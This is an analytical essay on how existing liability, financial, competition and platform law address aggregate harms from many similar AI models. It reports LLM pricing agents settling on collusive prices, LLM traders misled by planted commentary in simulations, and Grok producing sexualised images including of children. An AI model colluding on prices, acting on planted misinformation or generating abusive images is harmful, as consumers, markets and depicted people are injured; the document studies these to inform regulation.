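A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the general public, such as the use of a highway. A government can sue to have the nuisance removed without proving each resident's loss. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for home use, although nobody had shown whose paint was on which walls. The companies later settled for $305 million.

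This doctrine fits harm from many models better than the other older doctrines do, because it allows for several contributors, statistical evidence, and forward-looking remedies. A court could in theory order developers to pay for monitoring or to correct a shared fault.

Courts disagree about whether public nuisance law applies to products. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers. It reasoned that selling a lawful product rarely violates a public right and that the company had no control over the pills after selling them. The argument about control is weaker for a model that runs on its developer's servers. The argument about public rights is harder to answer, because thousands of people who can't get an interview have each suffered a private harm, and it is hard to identify a right to a varied labour market that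 they share with everyone else.

#### Collective actions

Collective actions make it worthwhile to sue over small losses by letting many people bring their claims together. The Directive allows someone to claim on behalf of injured people. A separate EU law lets approved bodies such as consumer associations sue for groups of consumers, but job applicants may not count as consumers.

In the United States, the members of a group must have enough in common to sue together. The Supreme Court rejected a class of about 1.5 million women in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) because local managers had decided pay and promotion in their own ways. Shared software can give a group enough in common. In *Mobley*, the judge thought the effect of Workday's recommendations was a question common to all the applicants, even though thousands of employers had used them.

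Monoculture is therefore easiest to challenge collectively when every decision relies on the same model. If the employers use different models, or each has fine-tuned its own version, the defendants will argue that every applicant has a different case. Joining claims also does not make a loss recoverable if the law does not recognise it, so it would not overcome the EU's exclusion of purely economic harm.

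### How far liability can fill the gap

Liability is attractive because nobody has to set a threshold or foresee the harm. A small firm with a weak model is as exposed to lawsuits as a frontier laboratory, and a court can find the developer, the modifier or the company that sold the product at fault. Litigation also brings out evidence that incident rules would not, such as how many applications Workday's tools had rejected. Kierans and colleagues add that the prospect of a negligence claim gives voluntary safety standards some legal force, because courts may look to those standards when deciding what was reasonable.

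Lawsuits are slow, however. Mobley first sued in February 2023 and got preliminary approval for a group claim more than two years later. By the time such a case ends, employers may have replaced the software several times. A settlement can also end a case before anyone establishes what went wrong, as happened in *Garcia*. A company has little reason to prevent a harm if the people who suffer it can't prove their own losses, even when the total is large.

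Aggregate harm could also produce more claims than a developer could pay. For nuclear power, American law handles this problem by capping liability for an accident at the amount of insurance the industry can obtain. Kierans and colleagues note that the cap does not limit the damage itself. The EU Directive forbids such caps, but it allows member states to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for people injured by defective products when no firm is liable or the liable firms are insolvent. A scheme that AI companies funded according to how much their systems are used in the market could compensate some victims whom courts can't help, but under the Directive it would still cover only injuries from defective products.

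## Checking what sectoral regulators can already do

Courts usually act after someone has been hurt, but a regulator can act earlier and can examine a whole industry without waiting for a claimant. Most regulators supervise one firm or product at a time. Since the 2008 crisis, though, many financial regulators have also had to watch for dangers to the whole system, which is called macroprudential regulation. In Britain this is the job of the Financial Policy Committee, whose main task, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), is to identify, monitor and reduce systemic risks. That task doesn't depend on training compute or on a single incident, so it can include harms that the frontier laws leave out.

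### How similar models could deepen a fall in prices

Suppose bad news arrives about some companies, and many investors' AI agents all interpret it the same way and sell. The companies' share prices fall by 5%. Another 50 funds do not sell. Before the fall, each held €100 million of these shares, financed with €75 million of borrowed money and €25 million of its own. Each fund's lenders let it hold shares worth up to four times its own money.

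After the fall, each fund's shares are worth €95 million and its own money has shrunk from €25 million to €20 million. It is now allowed to hold only €80 million of shares, so it has to sell €15 million, even if it thinks they are cheap. Together the 50 funds must sell €750 million, which pushes prices down further and forces more sales. If the agents had disagreed about the news, some would have bought what others were selling, and the first fall might have been much smaller.

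Like borrowing, stop-loss orders can make a fall in prices lead to further falls. These orders are automatic instructions to sell when a price drops to a set level, and *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes agents that use them. Agents with similar training may choose similar levels, and their orders would then trigger at the same time.

### Experiments with language-model traders

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, set out the underlying mathematics. Part of each trader's behaviour corrects the price, by buying when an asset is cheap and selling when it is dear. The rest comes from other things, such as a response to recent trends. In a large crowd, these other responses should mostly cancel out, but only if they are unrelated:

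variance of the crowd's average = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance of one trader's other responses, ρ is the average correlation between traders, and N is the number of traders. The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second stays the same.

To estimate these quantities, the researchers gave seven language models 64 market scenarios and subtracted the part of each model's trades that a gap between price and true value could explain. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model. If 100 traders acted independently, the variance of their average would be about 0.0002. Because the models' responses were correlated, the variance of the average could not fall below 0.010, however many traders there were.

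Pairs of models that did better on general tests of ability were more strongly correlated, but coming from the same company made no significant difference. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern for wrong answers. The 21 pairs came from only seven models, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would be. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a more striking result from a prediction market, where ten forecasting models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

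Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in one asset for 100 rounds. The asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders used a language model, and the others bought and sold at random. As the share of language-model traders grew, the price followed the true value more closely. Their similarity helped here because they all had accurate information and pushed the price in the right direction.

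The result reversed when every agent received the same misleading commentary. In each round, eight comments claimed that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high. In markets with only language-model traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline. Every trade had moved the price towards its true value under neutral commentary, but with the misleading comments, 68% of trades by Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% by Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so.

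This was a harsh test, because every agent saw the same false claims and nobody offered an opposing view. It also compared the agents with random traders rather than human professionals, who can panic together too. But the simulation had no lenders to force further sales, so in that respect it may understate the danger.

Other experiments are more reassuring. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve System, repeated classic studies of herding using language models in place of people. The models relied more on their own information than people do and were less inclined to copy other traders. Instructions that stressed maximising profit could still lead them to herd.

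These findings are compatible, because traders can act alike without copying one another. Hansen and Lee tested whether a model follows other traders, whereas Ross and colleagues tested whether models respond in the same way to the same information. A regulator that looked only for copying would miss models that act alike independently.

Financial authorities consider the danger plausible but unproven. In *Financial Stability in Focus*, published in April 2025, the Bank of England warned that wider use of AI in trading could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from major economies, lists correlated trading among the main ways that AI could make finance less stable. It reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring AI.

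### Stress tests and limits on borrowing

An ordinary bank stress test applies the same hypothetical recession to each bank and calculates how much the bank would lose and whether it would survive. The test can miss what happens when all the banks try to limit their losses in the same way.

The Bank of England also runs system-wide exercises. It describes a shock to banks, funds and other firms, asks what each would do, and combines their answers. If 30 firms plan to sell the same bonds and none plans to buy, the plans cannot all work, even if each looks reasonable alone. In effect, the exercise tests for aggregate harm. The current one covers private markets, such as loans and company stakes that don't trade on an exchange, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026).

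AI complicates the exercise because a fund's managers may not know what their trading agent would do in an unfamiliar crisis. A regulator could instead ask firms to run their agents through the same scenario and submit the resulting trades. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank is already using scenarios and simulations to study AI, and is working with other countries on the risk that herding could amplify a sell-off. The Bank denies a parliamentary committee's accusation that it took a "wait-and-see" approach.

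Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, told the committee that the work could also explore how trading agents' goals should take account of public policy, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*. An agent might, for example, be scored lower for selling heavily into a falling market. This would probably have to be compulsory, since a fund that held back while its rivals sold could lose money. *Agentic Trading* warns that such simulations are better at suggesting what might go wrong than at predicting it.

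Exchanges have a blunter tool, the circuit breaker, which halts trading when prices move too far and gives people time to check whether the news is true. A halt would have helped against the false comments in Ross and colleagues' simulation if someone had corrected them before trading resumed.

The most useful tools may have nothing to do with AI. If the 50 funds had borrowed €50 million each instead of €75 million, a 5% fall would have left each with €45 million of its own money, well within the lenders' limit, and none would have had to sell. A regulator that limits borrowing can therefore reduce the damage without knowing which models anyone uses, or even whether AI caused the first fall. However, regulators generally have much more control over borrowing by banks than by hedge funds.

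### Limits on concentration

Banking rules generally stop a bank from lending more than a quarter of its core capital to one borrower or connected group. No similar rule limits how many banks may rely on one AI model. The nearest EU rule is in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025. Before signing a contract for an important technology service, a firm must consider whether it would depend too heavily on a supplier it couldn't easily replace, but it doesn't have to find out how many competitors depend on the same supplier.

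Financial firms already depend considerably on outside AI suppliers. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that a survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found third-party AI in 53% of the systems that matter most to firms. In the regulators' 2024 survey, the three most common model suppliers accounted for 44% of the model suppliers that firms named.

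A cap on each supplier's share would limit the damage from an outage. It might do little about herding, because in Ross and colleagues' experiment models from different companies were not significantly less correlated than models from the same company. For herding, regulators would have to measure how differently the models behave rather than count suppliers.

### Supervising critical suppliers

The EU and Britain have both begun to supervise some of the technology companies that serve financial firms. Under DORA, the EU's three authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets can designate a supplier as critical. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities started with the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. According to the FMA's *European Supervisory Authorities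 publish list of critical ICT Service Providers*, they then considered each supplier's importance to the financial system, its role in critical functions, and how easily firms could replace it.

Unlike the compute thresholds, these criteria depend on who uses a service and for what, so a small model with many important users could qualify and an unused frontier model would not. Britain's regime works similarly, though the Treasury makes the decision.

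| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | Three EU financial authorities | The Treasury, generally on regulators' advice |
| Suppliers designated by early December 2026 | 19 | 9 |
| Specialist AI developers among them | None | None |
| What supervisors can do | Demand information, investigate, inspect and make recommendations | Apply rules on governance, supply chains, cybersecurity and other aspects of resilience |
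| Main limit | The supplier can explain why it will not follow a recommendation | Supervision covers only the resilience of particular services |

The EU's 19 critical ICT third-party providers include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but there is no timetable. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* notes that suppliers can also apply voluntarily, without waiting for the authorities.

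In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated as critical third parties by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. In July, the Treasury designated the cloud providers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Five more firms followed in November: BlackRock, Bloomberg, and the payment and financial-technology firms Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). By early December, the Treasury had designated the cloud providers but not the specialist AI developers.

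These regimes may already cover some AI indirectly. The big cloud companies all sell access to models, and Google also develops its own, so supervisors might be able to examine a model that a bank rents through a designated cloud service. In Britain, that depends on which services the designation covers.

Even full designation would address only part of the problem. According to the FCA, the British test is whether a supplier's disruption or failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A model outage that stops 40 banks from processing payments is plainly a disruption. But a model can also give 40 banks the same poor valuation without any interruption to its service. A supervisor might treat a badly flawed update as a failure, but it would be much harder to call it a failure when a sound model gives many banks similar advice.

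This difference also arises without language models. BlackRock's Aladdin platform, for example, provides investment-management technology to many financial institutions. The regime lets British regulators check that Aladdin keeps running, but not whether its users respond to the same figures by selling the same assets. To check that, regulators would have to use their powers over the users. Those firms also remain responsible for the risks from their suppliers, but each can answer only for its own decisions.

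Many suppliers are American, and Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that EU regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. EU and British authorities signed an agreement in January 2026 to cooperate on supervising critical suppliers, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). As a last resort, national authorities in the EU can make financial firms suspend their use of a supplier until it has dealt with the risks.

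### Prices that rise without an agreement

Competition authorities, like financial regulators, deal with whole markets. They have a long history of breaking up cartels, but AI pricing agents may set the same prices as a cartel without forming one.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested this in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) by simulating a market in which two competing firms each used a GPT-4 agent to set prices over 300 rounds. The agents could see past prices, sales and profits, and could leave notes for themselves, but could not communicate with each other. They were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or collusion.

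The agents settled on prices well above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far above. Prices were higher when the instructions told the agents not to undermine profitability than when they reminded them that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. In their notes, the agents often gave avoiding a price war as a reason not to cut prices.

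The petrol stations described earlier would have the same reason not to cut prices, especially if software lets them respond quickly. Suppose two of them each make €500 a day at a high price. If one cuts its price, it makes €900 a day until the other follows, and then each makes €100 a day. If the other takes a day to follow, the first station makes an extra €400 once and then makes €400 a day less than before. If the other uses software that responds in ten minutes, the first station makes less than €3 extra before its profit falls.

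The experiment had two firms, a stable market and a model that is now old. Real markets have new entrants, changing costs and customers who look elsewhere, all of which make high prices harder to sustain. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, 2024) provides some evidence from German petrol stations, though it concerns older pricing software. In markets with two or three stations, profit margins rose only when all of them had apparently adopted such software. The researchers had to infer adoption from changes in how prices moved.

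A competition authority that found such a pattern might still have no case. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between firms, and section 1 of America's Sherman Act applies only to a contract, combination or conspiracy. Firms that watch one another's prices and respond independently break neither rule. Courts have tolerated this among human managers for decades, partly because they can hardly order a firm to ignore its competitors' prices.

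The authority has a better case if the firms share confidential information through a common supplier. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would have to stop using competing landlords' current private data to set rents. But using the same software is not enough alone. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software, because the licences did not restrain competition between them.

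A general-purpose model is even further from the RealPage case. If every petrol station uses the same developer's model but no station's data reaches another, the developer is not passing information between competitors. California's new law on shared pricing algorithms, in force since January 2026, would probably not help either. It applies when firms use one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or when someone coerces another firm into following the algorithm's prices.

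Some competition authorities can act without proving an agreement between firms. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can investigate a whole market and order changes if a feature of that market harms competition, even if no firm has broken the law. Germany gave its competition authority a similar power in 2023. These authorities might limit how often petrol stations can change their prices, which would make a price cut worth more to the station that goes first. They could also ask firms to test their pricing agents against each other before using them.

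Market investigation powers suit aggregate harm because the authority examines outcomes across the market and can choose a remedy for all the firms together. But a British market investigation normally takes 18 months or more, and the firms may change AI models several times in that period. American federal law has no close equivalent to these powers.

### Regulators that examine one product or employer

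Medical-device rules require each product to be safe and to perform as its maker intends. Suppose two companies sell software that checks scans for tumours, and each product misses 5% of tumours. If the products share a base model and miss the same tumours, a patient whose hospital uses one gains nothing from a second opinion at a hospital that uses the other.

Both products could pass the same assessment with accurate evidence. A regulator would find the overlap only by comparing their mistakes on the same scans. American law often requires a manufacturer to compare a new device with one already on the market, but the purpose is to show that the new device is at least as safe and effective, so a device that made exactly the same mistakes as the older one would do well.

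Employment regulators have the same difficulty with applicants whom every employer rejects. They can investigate a biased employer, and sometimes its software supplier, but they have no general duty to keep a labour market varied.

Other harms cross sectors. Imagine that a bank, an insurer and a letting agency all check customers for fraud with products built on the same model, and the model treats an unusual but innocent address history as suspicious. One person may then lose a bank account, pay more for insurance and fail to rent a flat. A financial regulator might notice the first two harms, but lettings are outside its remit. Britain's critical-supplier regime similarly protects a model's services to finance but not its services to a hospital.

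Britain is particularly exposed to this problem because the government chose, in a 2023 white paper, to rely on existing regulators instead of creating a new AI authority. It gave them five common principles, such as safety and fairness, to apply in their own fields. This approach has real advantages, because the FCA understands trading, the medicines regulator understands clinical evidence, and neither has to decide whether a model is "frontier" before acting. But the principles did not give any regulator new powers over harms that fall between their remits. The regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications coordinate through a joint forum, which has no enforcement powers of its own and does not include the regulators of medicines or equality.

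### Where American federal policy is thin

The United States also relies heavily on sector regulators. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines 684 federal documents about AI from January 2020 to January 2026. It records which of 14 sectors and 24 risks each document covers, and compares the results with ratings from the 272 experts in the Delphi study described earlier.

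Finance and insurance had the largest gap between vulnerability and coverage. The experts' median rating for the sector was "extremely vulnerable" for 17 of the 24 risks, yet only 93 documents mentioned it, and 36 of those went into any detail. On fraud and scams, one of the risks for which finance got the highest rating, only 20% of the relevant documents mentioned the sector. Health care also combined high vulnerability with low coverage. (An Australian bank funded the Delphi study, but *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* states that it did not influence the data or analysis.)

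Nine of the 684 documents mentioned risks from interactions between AI systems, the category most relevant to aggregate harm, and one described measures against them in detail. Hung and colleagues observe that coverage tends to be thin where a harm is indirect or cumulative, or where nobody is clearly responsible for it.

The mapping is better evidence of what federal policymakers have written about AI than of what regulators could do. The documents include proposals that never became law, and they leave out most general laws, including many that banks must follow whether or not they use AI. A language model also did the classification, after the researchers had compared several models with human reviewers on six documents. The mapping therefore doesn't prove that American finance lacks regulation, and it may understate how much there is. This is less of a concern for interactions between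 AI systems, because fewer old rules cover them.

### Too few people and incomplete data

A regulator can have a mandate without the staff to use it. According to PayTechLaw, the DORA oversight team has about 30 supervisors for 19 suppliers, including some of the world's largest technology companies. Adding AI developers would require specialists whom those developers also want to hire. British regulators are asking for views until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of supervising critical suppliers, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). Charging the suppliers would at least let the budget grow as more of them are designated.

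Financial regulators have far better data than most other regulators. DORA's registers cover subcontractors behind critical services as well as direct suppliers, so they can reveal that several banks depend on one model through different software companies. The AI Act has no comparable register of deployers' suppliers. Even under DORA, though, a contract showing that a bank uses a model doesn't show how much weight the model's answers carry in the bank's decisions.

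Trading records contain some of the missing detail. EU rules require investment firms to identify the algorithm behind a trade when they report it, but not the model the algorithm runs on. If reports also named the model, supervisors could check whether agents that sold at the same time shared a model, or whether different models had made the same decision.

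## Checking whether platform law applies through the number of users

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online services in every sector. Its heaviest duties depend on how many people use a service, regardless of whether the service uses AI or how much compute went into its model. This makes the DSA the best working example of a reach-based duty.

### Who has the heaviest duties

The European Commission can designate an online platform or search engine as "very large" once it averages 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Under this law, a platform stores what its users provide and shows it to the public, as a social network or marketplace does.

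Companies count their own users, which can lead to disputes. The online shop Zalando had about 83 million users but argued that only about 30 million counted, because part of its business was selling its own goods. In 2025 the EU's General Court accepted the full 83 million, since Zalando couldn't show which users had seen only its own goods.

Under Article 34, a very large service must assess its systemic risks at least once a year, and again before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. The law lists four kinds:

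- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including privacy and freedom from discrimination;
- negative effects on public debate, elections and public security;
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, children, or people's physical and mental well-being.

None of these requires a single incident, a number of deaths or an advanced capability. Under Article 35, the company must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds, such as redesigning a feature. It must also pay for an independent audit every year. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

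Article 40 gives vetted researchers a right to request a company's internal data to study these risks. The AI Act has no comparable right. A researcher could use Article 40 to measure a gradual harm that only the company can see, but each request covers only one company's data.

The European Commission is already applying these rules to harm that builds up gradually. Its complaint in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* is about a "rabbit hole effect", in which a feed keeps leading a user further into the same kind of material. Each video may be harmless alone. The software that chooses the videos doesn't have to be a general-purpose model, let alone a frontier one.

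A powerful model can also escape the DSA's heaviest duties, because they cover only platforms and search engines:

| Service | DSA's heaviest duties | AI Act's systemic-risk duties for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Video app with 100 million EU users and a small recommendation model | Yes | No |
| Frontier model that companies rent to write code | No | Yes |
| Recruitment package that every large employer uses | No | Only if the model inside it is classified as having systemic risk |
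| Companion app with 20,000 users and a small open-weight model | No | No |

The hiring example therefore mostly falls outside the DSA. Recruitment software may rank 50 million people, but it doesn't show their applications to the public. LinkedIn is a partial exception. The Commission has designated it, so it probably has to consider discrimination in how its own service ranks candidates for recruiters.

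### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, the first time it had designated an AI chatbot (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

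The Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine because it can search the web. Its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). But many ChatGPT conversations involve no search, and it is unclear whether OpenAI must assess those too. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare this to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messages.

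They see a case for including ordinary chats, because Article 34 also covers a service's "related systems". If that phrase is read narrowly, OpenAI would have to consider whether search results damage users' mental health, but could ignore the effects of months of private conversation. Most people who show signs of suicidal planning or emotional dependence are probably not searching the web at the time.

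Even the narrow reading covers some aggregate harms. If a chatbot answers a question from a newspaper's article, the reader may not visit the paper's site. One lost visit does no damage, but millions could put local papers out of business. Article 34 covers threats to media variety. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, is using its right to data to study whether Google's AI summaries have this effect. Researchers will be able to ask OpenAI for similar data.

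### Grok on X

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and users of Musk's social network X can call on it in their posts. In late 2025 and early 2026, many of them asked it to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of images of child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that figure from a sample. The group estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

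A single fake image injures the person in it, so most of this harm is not aggregate. A tester could have found the fault with one photograph and one request. X made the harm much larger by giving the tool to millions of people and giving the images an audience.

If abuse on this scale drives women out of public life, it may also cause an aggregate harm, such as a parliament with fewer women, that no single image would explain. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which 22% of women in politics who had suffered digital violence had considered giving up political work completely.

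The Commission told X in early January to keep its documents about Grok, and opened a formal investigation on 26 January. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features, and whether X sent the Commission a report on those risks before adding the features. On the same day, the Commission extended an investigation of X, open since December 2023, to cover the switch to a recommendation system based on Grok (PPC Land, *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*). So the same family of models may be both producing harmful pictures and selecting which posts people see.

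Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the British communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, and French prosecutors searched X's offices in Paris.

xAI announced technical limits on image generation in January. In June, however, *Wired* still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in a stock-market filing.

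Responsibility for what users do with Grok is still in dispute. xAI sued a South Carolina man, accusing him of using Grok to make images of child sexual abuse, while other lawsuits blame xAI (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*).

The Commission had not decided the Grok case by 3 December 2026, more than ten months after opening it. An earlier DSA case against X, over its blue ticks, advertising records and data for researchers, took two years to reach a €120 million fine. The Commission accepted X's proposed remedies only in July 2026, according to Lecourrier.vn's *L’UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l’amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

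### When one service comes under both laws

A model built into a very large platform may come under the AI Act as well as the DSA. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, regulators should presume that the provider of such a model has met the AI Act's corresponding duties, because the model is already subject to the DSA's risk-management rules. This is meant to keep companies from having to do the same work twice. The presumption ends if significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover, which might include help with building a biological weapon.

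The presumption in Recital 118 seems reasonable if the platform has assessed the model, but it depends on whether the DSA applies to the platform, not on the quality of the platform's assessment. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. On a generous reading of the recital, the fact that the DSA applies to X could excuse xAI from examining risks under the AI Act that X had never examined either. The AI Office could resist that reading, since a recital can't override the Act's articles. The presumption also applies only to the extent that the model is part of the platform, so it shouldn't cover other companies' products built on Grok.

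The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that amended the AI Act, addressed the supervision of these combined services. The Commission's original proposal called the DSA's risk assessments, mitigation and audits the "first point of entry" for checking AI systems inside very large platforms, with the AI Office keeping its power to enforce the AI Act afterwards. The final agreement strengthened the Office's powers over such systems, according to *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, a notice from Malta's data-protection authority, the IDPC. Because the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also supervises very large platforms under the DSA, one institution should now be able to compare what a company reports under each law.

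### Vague risks and self-assessment

Article 34 is broad enough to include many aggregate harms, but its breadth makes it hard to apply. The DSA lists kinds of systemic risk without defining the term. Critics cited in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* say this leaves the term's meaning open to political pressure and negotiation with the platforms. Experts from different fields can also measure the same risk in incompatible ways, and neither regulators nor companies have a principled way to choose between the measures. For example, a company can call the share of emotionally dependent users tiny, while a regulator points to how many people that is.

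The political pressure is not hypothetical. Vergnolle writes that the American administration is pressing European regulators to enforce the DSA less strictly.

The company is also the first to assess its own service, and can leave out inconvenient parts. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it in the assessment. X did consider child sexual abuse material in general, but one report called its spread a "low risk item".

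Meta is another example. On 3 December 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that the company had not done enough about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which use AI-generated images of public figures. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that the risk remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports. Yearly audits evidently did not solve the problem. But the Commission could build its case on millions of advertisements seen billions of times, without proving what any one victim had lost, which would be difficult through incident reports or individual lawsuits.

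### A ban that applies at any size

The Omnibus also banned "nudifiers", AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include the ban, but EU governments and the Parliament each added a version in the spring (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The Parliament approved the final law in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026).

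Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell, supply or use such a system in the EU, or one that makes images of child sexual abuse. According to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the ban covers systems designed to make these images. It also covers general systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them, if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. A chatbot like Grok could fall into the second group.

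The EU ban on AI nudification apps applies regardless of the number of users or the training compute. National authorities and the AI Office enforce it, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and victims can also go to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission is accepting comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

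Lawmakers could write this rule because they could describe the forbidden output, and an inspector can test one system for it. The same approach would not work for applicants whom every employer rejects. An employer could not follow a ban on rejecting people whom everyone else has rejected without knowing its competitors' decisions.

### Many small services

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudifier websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban began. The tenth, a site under Estonian law, appeared to be offline, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, but the sites show how hard small services are to police.

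Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated photograph, to avoid using a real person's. None refused it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. This does not prove that the sites broke the law, because the photograph showed no real person whose consent could be missing. Mantzarlis suggests letting investigators test with real photographs that people have donated. At least two sites sent photographs to a model labelled Qwen, the name of Alibaba's open-weight family, so banning a site does not remove the model behind it.

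The ten sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Even if every visit came from a different person, the sites' combined audience would be a seventh of the DSA's threshold. The number of users is a poor measure of how badly a service treats the people in its pictures, most of whom have never visited it.

Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes or similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to such material, 46 of them women. For some of the 50, they found only a leftover search record or a page advertising a nudifier. The sites are small and often based outside the EU. Under the DSA, these sites mainly have to respond when someone reports illegal content, so a victim has to find each image before reporting it.

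One way around this is to act through the large companies that small sites depend on. On 2 December the Commission used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of nudifiers. Shultz and colleagues would go further and impose duties on payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars, which the DSA's rules for very large services do not cover.

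That approach works only if there is something recognisable to remove. Suppose 3,000 companion apps each have 20,000 European users and run the same open-weight model, which makes people slightly more isolated. Together they have 60 million accounts, though some people will use several apps. An app store can count downloads but can't see conversations, and no app does anything obviously illegal. The DSA has no rule for adding up the users of separate services that share a model. Under the AI Act, the Commission can consider how many registered business users a model has when deciding whether to designate it, but a developer that lets anyone download its model may have no register of them.

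## Predicting how firms respond when only one layer is regulated

A legal duty on one firm in the supply chain can change how much work the other firms do. If recruitment-software companies must correct age bias before they sell a product, the developer of the underlying model may stop correcting it, because its customers now have to. The products could end up more biased than before. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to work out when this could happen. In its model, each firm makes its most profitable choice while anticipating what the other will do.

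### Two firms and one product

The developer moves first and brings the product's safety from zero to b0. A specialist, such as the recruitment-software company, then adapts the product and raises its safety to b1. Safer products sell better, so the revenue is r × b1. The developer gets a share d of it and the specialist gets the rest. Each firm pays for its own safety work, at a cost that depends on c0 or c1:

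developer's payoff = d·r·b1 − c0·b0²

specialist's payoff = (1 − d)·r·b1 − c1·(b1 − b0)²

Because of the squared terms, each further step in safety costs more than the last. Before the firms start, a regulator can set a minimum for b0, for b1 or for both. If either firm would lose money, it stays out of the market and neither firm earns anything.

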